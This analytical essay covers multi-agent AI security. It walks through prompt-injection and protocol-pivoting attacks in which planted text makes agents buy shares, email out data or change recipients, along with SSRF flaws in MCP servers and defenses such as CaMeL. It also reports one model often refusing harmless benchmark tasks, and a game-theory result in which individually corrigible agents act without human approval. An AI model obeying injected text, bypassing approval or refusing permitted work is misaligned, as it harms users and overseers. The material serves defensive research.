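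Unit 42 acknowledges that this doesn't reveal a vulnerability in A2A. Remote agents often need more information, so a useful protocol must let them ask for it. The financial assistant treated each new message as part of the task because it arrived in the session opened for that task. But a session only links messages to a conversation, without guaranteeing that they serve the purpose the user's agent had in starting it.

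Unit 42 assumed that the victim's agent had already connected to the attacker's. For the share purchase, the attacker also knew which tools the financial assistant had, and the assistant could trade without confirmation. Unit 42 reports no success rates and had not seen the attack used outside its own tests. It argues that a malicious agent can build up trust over several turns, but doesn't compare these attacks with making the same request in a single message. Some models might have complied with that single message, as most did in Lupinacci and colleagues' tests.

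Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls every agent. This rules out a malicious remote agent, but hostile text can still reach the agents, as it did through Costello's ServiceNow ticket.

Cryptographically signed AgentCards, one of the suggested defences, would make impersonation harder, but they wouldn't have stopped the research assistant, which could have signed its own card and then misbehaved. Unit 42 mainly recommends having a person confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence. This would also address the weakness in BodySnatcher, where Costello sent the approval through the same connection as the request.

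Another suggestion is to compare each message with the user's original request and end the session if the conversation drifts from it. This might catch a share purchase during a news search, but it is less likely to catch the clarifying questions, because the attacker can make them sound relevant. Developers could also use ordinary code to block the purchase tool in any session opened for news, which would work however persuasive the messages were.

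### Protocol pivoting

Many systems use both standards, and an attacker can move from one to the other. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, calls this protocol pivoting in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). The table follows his four steps. He states the assumptions in steps 2 and 3, and those in steps 1 and 4 are inferences from what happens in each step.

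| Step | What happens | What the receiving part assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent reads content that contains an injected instruction. | The content is only data. |
| 2 | The agent calls an MCP tool that reaches an internal service. | The arguments come from an authorised host that has vetted them. |
| 3 | The agent delegates a task to a second agent over A2A. | The second agent can extend the first agent's trust to the task. |
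| 4 | The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. | The second agent is acting on the first agent's wishes. |

Better identity checks within each protocol wouldn't necessarily break this chain, because they would show the second agent who sent the task but not that a stranger's text led to it.

*Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint, attributes the problem to separately designed protocols, each with a security model "that assumes it operates alone". It describes attacks that move from MCP to A2A, as in the table, and attacks that move the other way, in which a malicious agent impersonates a trusted one over A2A to gain access to tools. In a third scenario, text that arrives through one protocol influences what an agent does through the other.

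In October 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported repairs that followed from Syed's work. Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia had each fixed a server-side request forgery flaw in an MCP server. The flaw concerns step 2 of the chain. A server takes an address from an agent and sends a request there without checking where the address leads. The server may be able to reach internal machines that an outsider can't, including cloud services that issue credentials. It is then a confused deputy that misuses its position inside the network.

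Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) describes a flaw in its MCP Toolbox for Databases. The software cleaned up the input it received, but it followed redirects (replies that send the requester to another address) without checking the final destination. An attacker, or a malicious prompt in the data, could make it send requests to internal machines. Google rated the severity at 8.0 out of 10, and a US government assessment in the same record lists no exploitation.

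Google's repair added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges, along with protection against DNS rebinding. In DNS rebinding, a domain name leads to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects. If a(u, t) is the address that the name u leads to at time t, then

a(u, t₀) is public ⇏ a(u, t₁) is public

Syed therefore recommends checking the address at the moment of connection, and again after every redirect.

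JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation, one limited to approved domains and one that fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched a caller's address. Weaviate restricted the settings of one module to Google's own addresses. The details about JPMorgan and Weaviate come from Syed, and Google published its own record and credited him. He also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

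These repairs show that the weakness in step 2 exists in real software. They don't show whether a second agent would accept a task that came from an injection, which is the part of protocol pivoting that crosses from one protocol to the other.

### A flaw in MCP, or an old web vulnerability?

Syed argued in May that the flaw was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. He regards the five repairs as confirmation. The prediction was correct but fairly safe, because server-side request forgery was a familiar web vulnerability long before MCP, and some teams that write software to fetch addresses would make this mistake under any protocol. Five cases are also weak evidence unless we know how many servers Syed examined. JPMorgan's case counts somewhat against him, since its developers checked addresses in one tool and had started from a project without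 the flaw.

NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, puts the Google flaw in the general category for server-side request forgery. *Otto Support*, from the security company Bishop Fox, likewise describes such flaws in MCP servers as "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". *Breaking the Control Plane*, a TROOPERS conference talk, agrees that the flaws are classic but argues that they do more damage in systems run by agents, because MCP servers often have production credentials and broad network access. An attacker who can't contact a server directly may still reach it by placing text where an agent with access will read it.

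Protocol pivoting begins with prompt injection, but it also depends on the second agent accepting the first agent's authority. A designer may be able to change whether it does, even if nobody can prevent injections. Christian Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, explains how prompt injection can carry an attack between otherwise isolated systems by exploiting an agent's delegated authority, without new network paths or stolen credentials. He considers this a new form of lateral movement, the security term for an attacker's spread from one system to another.

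There is better evidence for a structural problem than the five repairs. *Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP* tested agents connected to several servers, one of them compromised. The compromised server offered a logging tool that secretly collected data. Agents called it on their own initiative in 90.7% of 360 interactions, and it captured all the banking operations that involved other servers. Those other servers didn't need to have a bug, because the model combines information from every server in one shared context. The paper concludes that the confidentiality of everything the agent can access is limited by the least secure server:

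confidentiality of the agent's data ≤ min(security of server 1, …, security of server n)

Checking web addresses properly would not change this, and it would leave steps 3 and 4 of Syed's chain open. Google and JPMorgan therefore fixed ordinary flaws that each could repair alone. The structural problem comes from shared context and delegated trust, and part of it arises where MCP meets A2A, not in MCP alone. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that no existing framework examines the security of such boundaries.

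### When the standard is to blame

Whether MCP is at fault is less clear than it was with WPA2. Syed claims in his draft that MCP has no normative security requirements, meaning none that an implementation must meet to conform. The July rules on tokens contradict this. Even in June, when he published the draft, OSV's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026) cited an MCP security warning that servers should check the origin of incoming connections. Earlier versions of Google's toolbox gave users no way to check the origin's host. Google was responsible for that omission because the standard already included a warning about the danger.

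When a standard doesn't cover a risk, one way to assign responsibility is to ask whether a single implementer could have prevented the attack. JPMorgan could have, by checking addresses in both tools. But an agent that receives a task over A2A may need to know whose text led to the task in order to judge it, and it can learn this only if the sending agent passes on a record of provenance. Such a record is useful between companies only if their agents write and read it in the same format. Setting that format is the job of a standard, so its designers bear more responsibility for missing provenance records than for an unchecked web address.

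Many developers also rely on software development kits (SDKs), ready-made libraries that implement the protocol for them. Kale puts downloads of MCP's main SDKs at close to half a billion a month. In *MCP Security Research*, the blogger felixbillieres found that a malicious server could refuse a client's request and direct the client to any address for authorisation details. The official Python and TypeScript SDKs then fetched that address without checking its origin. A developer could use the SDK as intended and still inherit the flaw, so most of the blame belongs to the SDK's maintainers. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate, which suggests it already had a similar one but doesn't show whether it accepted responsibility.

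### The case for a small protocol

MCP's maintainers have reasons to leave some security rules out of the standard. The Agentic AI Foundation says the central idea of the July revision is a smaller, clearer core protocol. Futurum Group, an analyst firm, reported in April that MCP would keep its narrow scope while A2A handled coordination between agents.

A protocol's designers can't know what every tool needs to do. A tool that fetches public documentation has no reason to contact internal machines, but a database tool may exist to do so, and a ban on internal addresses would break it. A general rule to sanitize input wouldn't have been enough, because Google's toolbox already sanitized input and was still vulnerable. Mandatory OAuth would add work for a developer whose local server handles no sensitive data.

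Developers may adopt MCP without adding the protections it leaves to them. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls MCP the de facto standard for connecting AI services. According to TechInformed, the agency warned that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model.

McCaffrey presents the July revision as security hardening, and its token rules support that description. Kale argues, also correctly, that the revision moved enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines at each end. For example, some servers applied their access controls during the handshake, so Syed had advised servers to refuse tool calls until it was complete. The new version has no handshake, so developers who relied on it need to put those checks elsewhere.

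A small protocol can still be clear about what implementers must not assume. In a discussion of the July changes to authorisation, the Agentic AI Foundation recommends making trust relationships "explicit and verifiable". Syed's draft, for example, requires servers to treat all tool arguments as untrusted. Under that rule, JPMorgan's developers would know not to rely on the caller, but they would still decide which addresses their tools should reach. However, the draft is only an informational proposal that expires on 3 December 2026, and MCP's implementers do not have to follow it.

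## CaMeL: a design that states what it trusts

Syed's draft tells developers not to trust what an agent sends them, but leaves them to decide what to check. CaMeL, a design for a whole agent, specifies what to check. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. They assumed that a language model may obey instructions in a stranger's text, so they designed the rest of the agent to limit the harm instead of trying to make the model immune to prompt injection.

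CaMeL builds on an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. It has three main parts:

- The planner is a language model that sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and it never sees what the tools return.
- The reader, which CaMeL calls the quarantined model, extracts facts from untrusted text, such as an email address. It can't call tools.
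- The interpreter is ordinary code that runs the program. It tags every value with its provenance and with the people who may read it, and it checks a policy before each tool call.

CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although unlike Hardy's they don't grant access by themselves. If the program computes a value v from v₁ to vₙ, the tags combine cautiously:

sources(v) = sources(v₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(vₙ)

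readers(v) = readers(v₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(vₙ)

### One email, step by step

Suppose Bob emails the user to ask for a document and gives an address for it. The user tells the agent to send Bob what he wants. The planner, which hasn't seen the email, writes a program along these lines:

1. email = Bob's latest email
2. name = the document that the email asks for, according to the reader
3. address = the address that the email gives, according to the reader
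4. file = the document called name
5. send file to address

Bob's email quotes a message from a stranger. That message contains a hidden instruction to send the document to the stranger's address and then delete the original.

The deletion can't happen because the planner finished the program before the email was opened, the program has no step that deletes anything, and the reader has no tools.

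The change of address is harder to stop. The reader may well return the stranger's address, and step 5 would then run as planned with the wrong recipient. Willison's original arrangement had this flaw, and he credits the CaMeL paper with finding it. In CaMeL, the address is tagged as coming from the email. If the policy allows sending only to recipients the user already trusts, the interpreter blocks step 5 or asks the user.

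The interpreter would do the same if Bob really had a new address, because it only enforces a rule about where a recipient's address may come from and doesn't check whether the address is right. A plan that took Bob's address from the user's contacts would avoid the problem, much as a recovery tool does if it looks up the registered email address itself.

### What CaMeL guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent follows a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs but can't add one. The second is that every tool call satisfies a security policy S.

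At ServiceNow, the agents' specification was separate from the customer's security policy. In CaMeL, the specification includes enforcing the security policy S, so an agent that conforms to the specification can't violate S.

The guarantee still has the form E ⇒ M. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the assumption E includes trust in the user's prompt, the system prompt and the output of some tools. Someone must also have labelled the data sources correctly, the interpreter must carry the tags correctly, and S must forbid what the owner wants forbidden. But E doesn't require a model to resist a hostile email, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

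The assumption about the interpreter is partly false. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, and they found gaps in it. For example, CaMeL tags a variable as secret if a secret causes the program to change it, but not if a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, even though the unchanged value can reveal just as much. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text can make it count as trusted. Developers can fix these bugs in ordinary code, but until they do, the program falls short of the guarantee its design is meant to provide.

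### What CaMeL doesn't cover

A plan can comply with control-flow integrity and still give an attacker complete freedom. In one test by Garby and colleagues, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies switched off, CaMeL's planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose what the agent did without adding a branch to the plan.

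A more basic limit is that provenance shows where data came from but not whether it is right, as with the supplier's bank details. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, on an interpreter with machine-checked security proofs. Only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. The plan explicitly allowed payment based on the file, which Randori's designers permit because some tasks are otherwise impossible.

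CaMeL's policies can send such a payment to the user for approval. As with ServiceNow's supervised agents, this depends on the user's attention, and Willison quotes the paper's warning about "user fatigue". Someone also has to write and update the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that asking ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

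### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

A CaMeL agent treats whoever calls it as its user, even if the caller is another agent that is passing on a stranger's text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL with no security policies. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. This instruction never reached the first two agents' planners, and their plans didn't change. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted text, into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the text as part of its user's request and added a step that emailed the data out.

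All three agents kept their guarantees. The notification agent assumed its instructions contained only trusted text, but the orchestrator had guaranteed only that its own plan was trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that such a system can always fail if it has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, and if its agents can pass results on and use them in later instructions.

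The fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels, one for the instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and one for data, which the planner can refer to by name but can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the provenance tags stay attached to the data. This works for a hierarchy in which each agent has one parent, but it doesn't yet cover agents that communicate as equals or share a memory, as in *Agents of Chaos*.

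### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks, such as managing email or paying bills, with attacks hidden in the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided its tools among several agents and ran the benchmark with and without CaMeL, again with no policies. The first three columns of figures show how many ordinary tasks the agents completed without attacks.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
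|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

(Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test. Its task figures cover only the 45 tasks without refusals.)

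With CaMeL in each agent, at most 0.5% of attacks succeeded on any model, and with multi-CaMeL none did. The two strongest models lost the least work, but these attacks rarely or never worked on them even without these defenses. That doesn't show that the models are safe, because the attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model tested.

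In tests by Garby and colleagues, turning on CaMeL's policies nearly halved the number of runs it completed. They ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each on two models. With policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs on GPT-5.2 and 34 on MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, it completed 18 on each. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but without them only 5 of 622 attacks had succeeded. On this benchmark, nearly all the protection came from keeping the planner away from untrusted text, and the policies stopped only the last few attacks. An attacker who knew the design would target the data in those remaining cases, so this result probably understates the policies' value.

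*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, in a run on the full benchmark, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw itself, which lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59. Both comparisons come from designers of rival systems, who had more reason to tune their own system than CaMeL. Peters-Gill's team, however, includes one of CaMeL's designers.

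### Two other ways to handle trust between agents

ControlValve comes from the researchers behind the control-flow hijacking experiments. As Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, the system fixes in advance a graph G of which agent may call which. Ordinary code then allows agent a to call agent b only if

(a, b) ∈ G

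Summarising a webpage doesn't require the code agent, so G should not include a call to it, and the attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated would stop there. If the task does require the code agent, G includes the call, and the graph allows it whether the program to be run is legitimate or the attacker's. ControlValve therefore adds rules about the context of a call, and a language model judges whether the call follows them. Villa and colleagues note that this protects little if the generated rules are too loose.

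A-Trust, described in *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025), scores messages instead of restricting calls. It uses six small classifiers trained on a language model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each piece of a text. The classifiers detect messages that are false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The system blocks a message if any of the six scores exceeds its threshold.

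In He and colleagues' main tests, A-Trust detected 77–90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7–10% of messages in runs without an attack. It reduced the success rate of one attack, which altered messages between agents to make the system refuse its work, from 74–95% to 14–25%. When the researchers also removed any agent with more than 80% of its recent messages flagged, they caught every malicious agent and no innocent ones.

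The A-Trust paper discusses attackers who know about the system but doesn't test any. It treats refining messages against the scores as unrealistic because outsiders can't reach the scoring system. But the default version runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a model anyone can download, and the code and data are public, so an attacker could practise on a copy. A-Trust also doesn't score whether the sender has the right to make a request, so a clear, relevant and well-written email about a supplier's new bank account might pass on all six scores.

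| Part of the design | Trust assumption | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's planner | Untrusted text won't change the agent's task. | Nothing needs to: the planner never sees the text. |
| CaMeL's policies | This recipient may have this data. | A check of the tags |
| ControlValve's graph | This agent has reason to call that one. | A check against a fixed list |
| ControlValve's contextual rules | This call serves the task. | A model's estimate |
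| A-Trust | This message is reliable. | An estimate from six classifiers |

An estimate is still useful when no rule can settle a question, such as whether a statement is true, which no tag records. But an attacker can keep trying, and Willison writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade".

### Successors and products

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so it may do an hour's work before it reaches a forbidden step. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan first. It converts the program into a map of every path it could take, and a model checker searches the map for violations, as FDR did for the Needham–Schroeder protocol. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network:

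Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

If the planner leaves out the approval, the model checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planner tries again. CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, such as every open ticket being closed. It assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The extended design uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The plan stays safe, but a fake cookie banner can still cause the model that reads the screen to misread it.

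So far, commercial products have mostly borrowed ideas from CaMeL rather than used it directly. Google says that CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that reviews the browsing agent's proposed actions. The critic receives only metadata about each action, which keeps most hostile text away from it. But Chrome doesn't have CaMeL's guarantee, because its main planner still reads webpages and the critic is a model that can misjudge an action.

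Microsoft's products are closer to CaMeL in how they enforce policy, though they come from the company's own research. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels and policy checks that ship with its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, and an experimental version in GitHub's command-line coding assistant. In one example, Alex's agent has read a confidential sales email from Priya and a question about sales from Marco. A reply based on both may go only to people who could read both:

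{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't answer Marco without asking Alex, even though nobody has attacked it.

Microsoft sends these labels through an existing MCP metadata field and plans to propose a common format to the MCP community. A common format would give agents from different companies part of the provenance record they lack. But the labels also depend on trust assumptions. GitHub's MCP server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, which is wrong if an employee has pasted in a stranger's bug report.

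### Is a fixed plan too rigid?

CaMeL requires its planner to list the steps of a task in advance, but people want agents partly because they can't do this themselves. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. On a benchmark about industrial equipment, Fable 5's score fell from 88.4% to 67.0% with CaMeL in each agent, even with no policies, so better models don't reliably prevent the drop in performance.

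Some researchers openly accept limits on what agents can do as a good trade for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, praises a paper that takes this approach, with designs that deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

The benchmark figures also count as failures some cases where a careful owner would want the agent to stop. For example, if a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a file, and one of them is to pay a stranger, a secure agent should stop. Garby and colleagues quote the designers of another defence, who found that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". An ordinary agent completes those tasks because it trusts text it has no reason to trust. A secure agent could complete some of them by asking the user, but the user would then have more actions to approve.

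That answer doesn't help with the equipment tasks, where no policy was in force and the agent hadn't foreseen what it would need. For refunds or password resets, a company already knows the steps, so it loses little by setting the plan beforehand. A fixed plan does limit open-ended research, so it may be better to let the agent change its plan freely there but give it no authority to send, pay or delete.

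## What the cases share, and why sound parts do not make a secure whole

In cases as different as a login protocol, a help-desk ticket and a password reset, one part relied on another for something the other didn't provide, and an attacker was able to use someone else's authority. The table compares seven cases.

| Case | Who trusted whom, and for what | Had anyone guaranteed it? | Whose authority the attacker used | What the owner or designer called it |
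|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needham–Schroeder protocol | Bob trusted Alice to return his nonce only to him. | No. Alice returns it to whomever she called. | Alice's | Sound for honest users (Needham) |
| ServiceNow agents that recruit one another | The Record Management agent trusted another agent's request to reflect the administrator's wishes. | No | The administrator's | Intended behaviour |
| BodySnatcher | ServiceNow's platform trusted anyone with a shared secret and an email address to be the owner of that address. | No | The impersonated user's | A flaw, which ServiceNow patched |
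| Meta's support assistant | The assistant presumably trusted the recovery software to reject a wrong address. | Apparently, but the check failed. | Meta's own power to reset passwords | A working tool, with a bug elsewhere |
| Google's MCP Toolbox | The server trusted redirects to lead somewhere harmless. | No | The server's, inside the network | A flaw, which Google patched |
| Share purchase over A2A | The financial assistant trusted the research assistant's messages to serve the user's task. | No | The user's | Not a vulnerability in A2A (Unit 42, which doesn't own the protocol) |
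| Three CaMeL agents | The notification agent trusted its instructions to contain no stranger's text. | No. The orchestrator guaranteed only its own plan. | The user's | A limit of the design, which multi-CaMeL addresses |

In both ServiceNow's recruitment case and Google's, text from someone without access steered a program that had it. ServiceNow called this intended, while Google treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it. Google's repair was much easier, which probably explains part of the difference. But Lowe's repair to the Needham–Schroeder protocol was also easy, adding only one name, and Needham still held that the original met its criteria.

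It seems to matter more whether the attack broke a rule that people already recognised, as BodySnatcher did. Google's flaw was of a familiar type, but nobody had a settled rule about which agents may recruit which others. (Seven cases, picked because they are instructive, can't establish this.)

Some differences between the cases don't show up in the verdicts. If Meta's account is right, someone had built the check that the assistant needed, but it failed. In the other six cases, no one had promised such a check.

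The cases also differ in whether anyone was misidentified. Bob mistook Charlie for Alice, and ServiceNow's platform wrongly accepted Costello as an administrator, so a better identity check fixed both problems. In the recruitment attack, the share purchase and the CaMeL experiment, every party was who it appeared to be, so stronger authentication would not have helped. Finally, only Meta's case has known victims.

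### Two systems that leak only when connected

A system can be insecure even when its owners have checked each part for security and not just for conformance, as Daryl McCullough showed in the late 1980s in work that includes *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, gives a small example.

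Two systems, A and B, handle both secret and public messages. A system counts as secure if someone who sees only its public messages can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

System A receives secret messages and also sends some of its own at unpredictable times. Eventually it publicly outputs "stop", followed by "odd" or "even", depending on how many secret messages it had sent and received before stopping. The answer reveals nothing about the messages A received, because A could always have sent one more of its own and changed the answer, so A is secure. System B is also secure and works the same way, except that it receives "stop" as an input.

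Now connect them, so that each one's secret outputs go to the other and A's "stop" goes to B. Suppose they exchange n secret messages, while outsiders send a secret messages to A and b to B. A counts n + a and B counts n + b. The two counts add up to

2n + a + b

Since 2n is always even, the public answers differ exactly when a + b is odd. Anyone who sees "odd" from one system and "even" from the other knows that an outsider sent something secret. Each system had hidden its inputs among its own unpredictable messages, but the connection let the other system count those messages too, so they cancel out when the two answers are compared. This leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues warn that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

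A second system isn't even necessary. Ross Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, describes a device that combines two secret inputs, H₁ and H₂, with a random key R and publishes the result:

L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which cancels any value combined with itself. The device also sends R through a secret output. The device is provably secure on its own, because nobody can read L without R. But if someone connects the secret output to the second input, then H₂ = R, the two copies of R cancel, and the device publishes H₁.

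Both examples involve feedback, in which a system's output returns to its input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, a standard definition of secrecy, still holds when systems that satisfy it are combined without feedback. That result doesn't cover an AI orchestrator that hands out tasks and reads the replies, because this design creates a feedback loop.

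Abadi and Lamport's method of matching assumptions to guarantees doesn't directly apply here. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains that their method deals with properties of single runs, while secrecy of this kind depends on what else the system could have done. For example, if a system can produce any public output after any secret input, its outputs reveal nothing about the secret. If we keep only the runs in which the public output repeats the secret input, the output always reveals the secret, even though each remaining run was also possible in the secure system. The log of a single run therefore can't show whether a system of this kind leaks.

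McCullough's solution was to hold each part to a stricter condition, called restrictiveness. Roughly, a restrictive system must respond to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input came just before it. System B is not restrictive, because a secret message that arrives immediately before "stop" changes the count and leaves B no time to hide the change with a message of its own. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents restrictiveness as a property that composes, so that restrictive systems connected together form a restrictive system. Multi-CaMeL similarly puts a stricter rule on what each agent may pass on, so that the agents can safely work together. But practical tools often enforce weaker conditions. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) shows that the condition behind several such tools,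 including Jif and SPARK Examiner, can fail when two programs that satisfy it run in parallel.

These results are about subtle leaks, and most of the cases in the table were cruder. Nobody had shown that each of ServiceNow's agents was secure on its own. A closer parallel is what Ross Anderson calls the cascade problem. American rules let certain military systems handle Unclassified to Secret information, or Confidential to Top Secret, but no system could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret. Connecting one system of each kind at the Secret level created a combined system that handled both. Publishing ServiceNow's two agents to one channel had much the same effect, because one read text from people with few rights and the other could change records.

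### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Like secrecy, this property can be missing from a group even when each member has it on its own, as Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*.

In their model, an agent can act without permission, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. It is unsure how much its action is worth. The human knows, but sometimes chooses badly. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as either alternative. When its belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this holds if

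|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where β measures how error-prone the human is. An agent therefore defers when it is unsure of itself, and stops deferring when it is confident or thinks poorly of the human's judgement.

In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. When σ and β are both 1, an agent is corrigible if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them. Agent 1 expects the following payoffs.

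| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switch off | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Agent 1 prefers to wait when agent 2 is off, so it counts as corrigible. When agent 2 is running, agent 1 prefers to act, because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but since agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting, and both launch their campaigns without asking.

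Agent 1's preference for waiting when alone is only 0.01, so this example is close to the boundary. However, Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under many ways of combining the two actions' values. The exception is plain addition, where running both campaigns is worth exactly the sum of running each. In that case, any number of corrigible agents stay corrigible together. Even a small bonus for running both can change this. An agent with a mean of 0.4 is corrigible alone, but if the other agent acts, a bonus of 0.15 raises the relevant mean to 0.55, which is over the limit.

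The proof assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate, and know each other's fixed beliefs. It also assumes that there is one overseer and that everybody receives the same real payoff. The overseer must sometimes make mistakes, because waiting could never turn out worse than acting if the overseer always picked the best option. Real language models may not weigh expected payoffs at all. The result shows that corrigibility can disappear when agents are combined, but not how often this would happen.

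The problem may be worse when agents have rival owners. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each side gets a payoff of 6. But if one system expects the other to act, it expects 3 for acting and only 2 for waiting, so both may act and get 3 each instead of 6.

### What a thousand clean tests support

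Agrawal and colleagues define individual corrigibility with the other agent switched off, which is also how developers test a single agent. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 independent tasks and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

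p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

That bound is useful, but an agent that handles 100,000 tickets a day could still fail on 300 of them. The bound also holds only for tasks that resemble the tests. If one ticket in a million contains an instruction like Costello's, and the agent obeys it every time, a random sample of 1,000 tickets would include such a ticket about 0.1% of the time, so the agent would almost certainly pass. But an attacker can make the agent fail by deliberately writing one such ticket.

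Adding a second agent with an equally clean record brings in another unknown. For the two together,

P(system fails) ≤ P(agent 1 fails) + P(agent 2 fails) + P(system fails although neither agent does)

The tests put an upper bound of about 0.3% on each of the first two terms for ordinary tasks. They don't measure the last term, which accounts for most of the cases in the table. A test of the whole team would measure it, but the result would apply only until someone added another agent.

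Agents also may not fail independently. If two checkers each miss 1% of bad requests for unrelated reasons, both will miss 0.01% of them. If they share a blind spot, the figure could be as high as 1%. For this reason, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, lists building agents on the same model as a risk factor.

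Testing agents individually is still useful. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak on a chain of three agents, in which the first plans a task, the second carries it out and the third criticises the work. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the mistakes they received.

### Would one powerful agent fail in the same way?

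The trouble in these cases might come from giving software too much authority, rather than from the number of agents. One way to test this is to imagine merging the agents in a case into one that has all their tools and sees everything they saw. If the attack would still work, dividing the work wasn't what made it possible.

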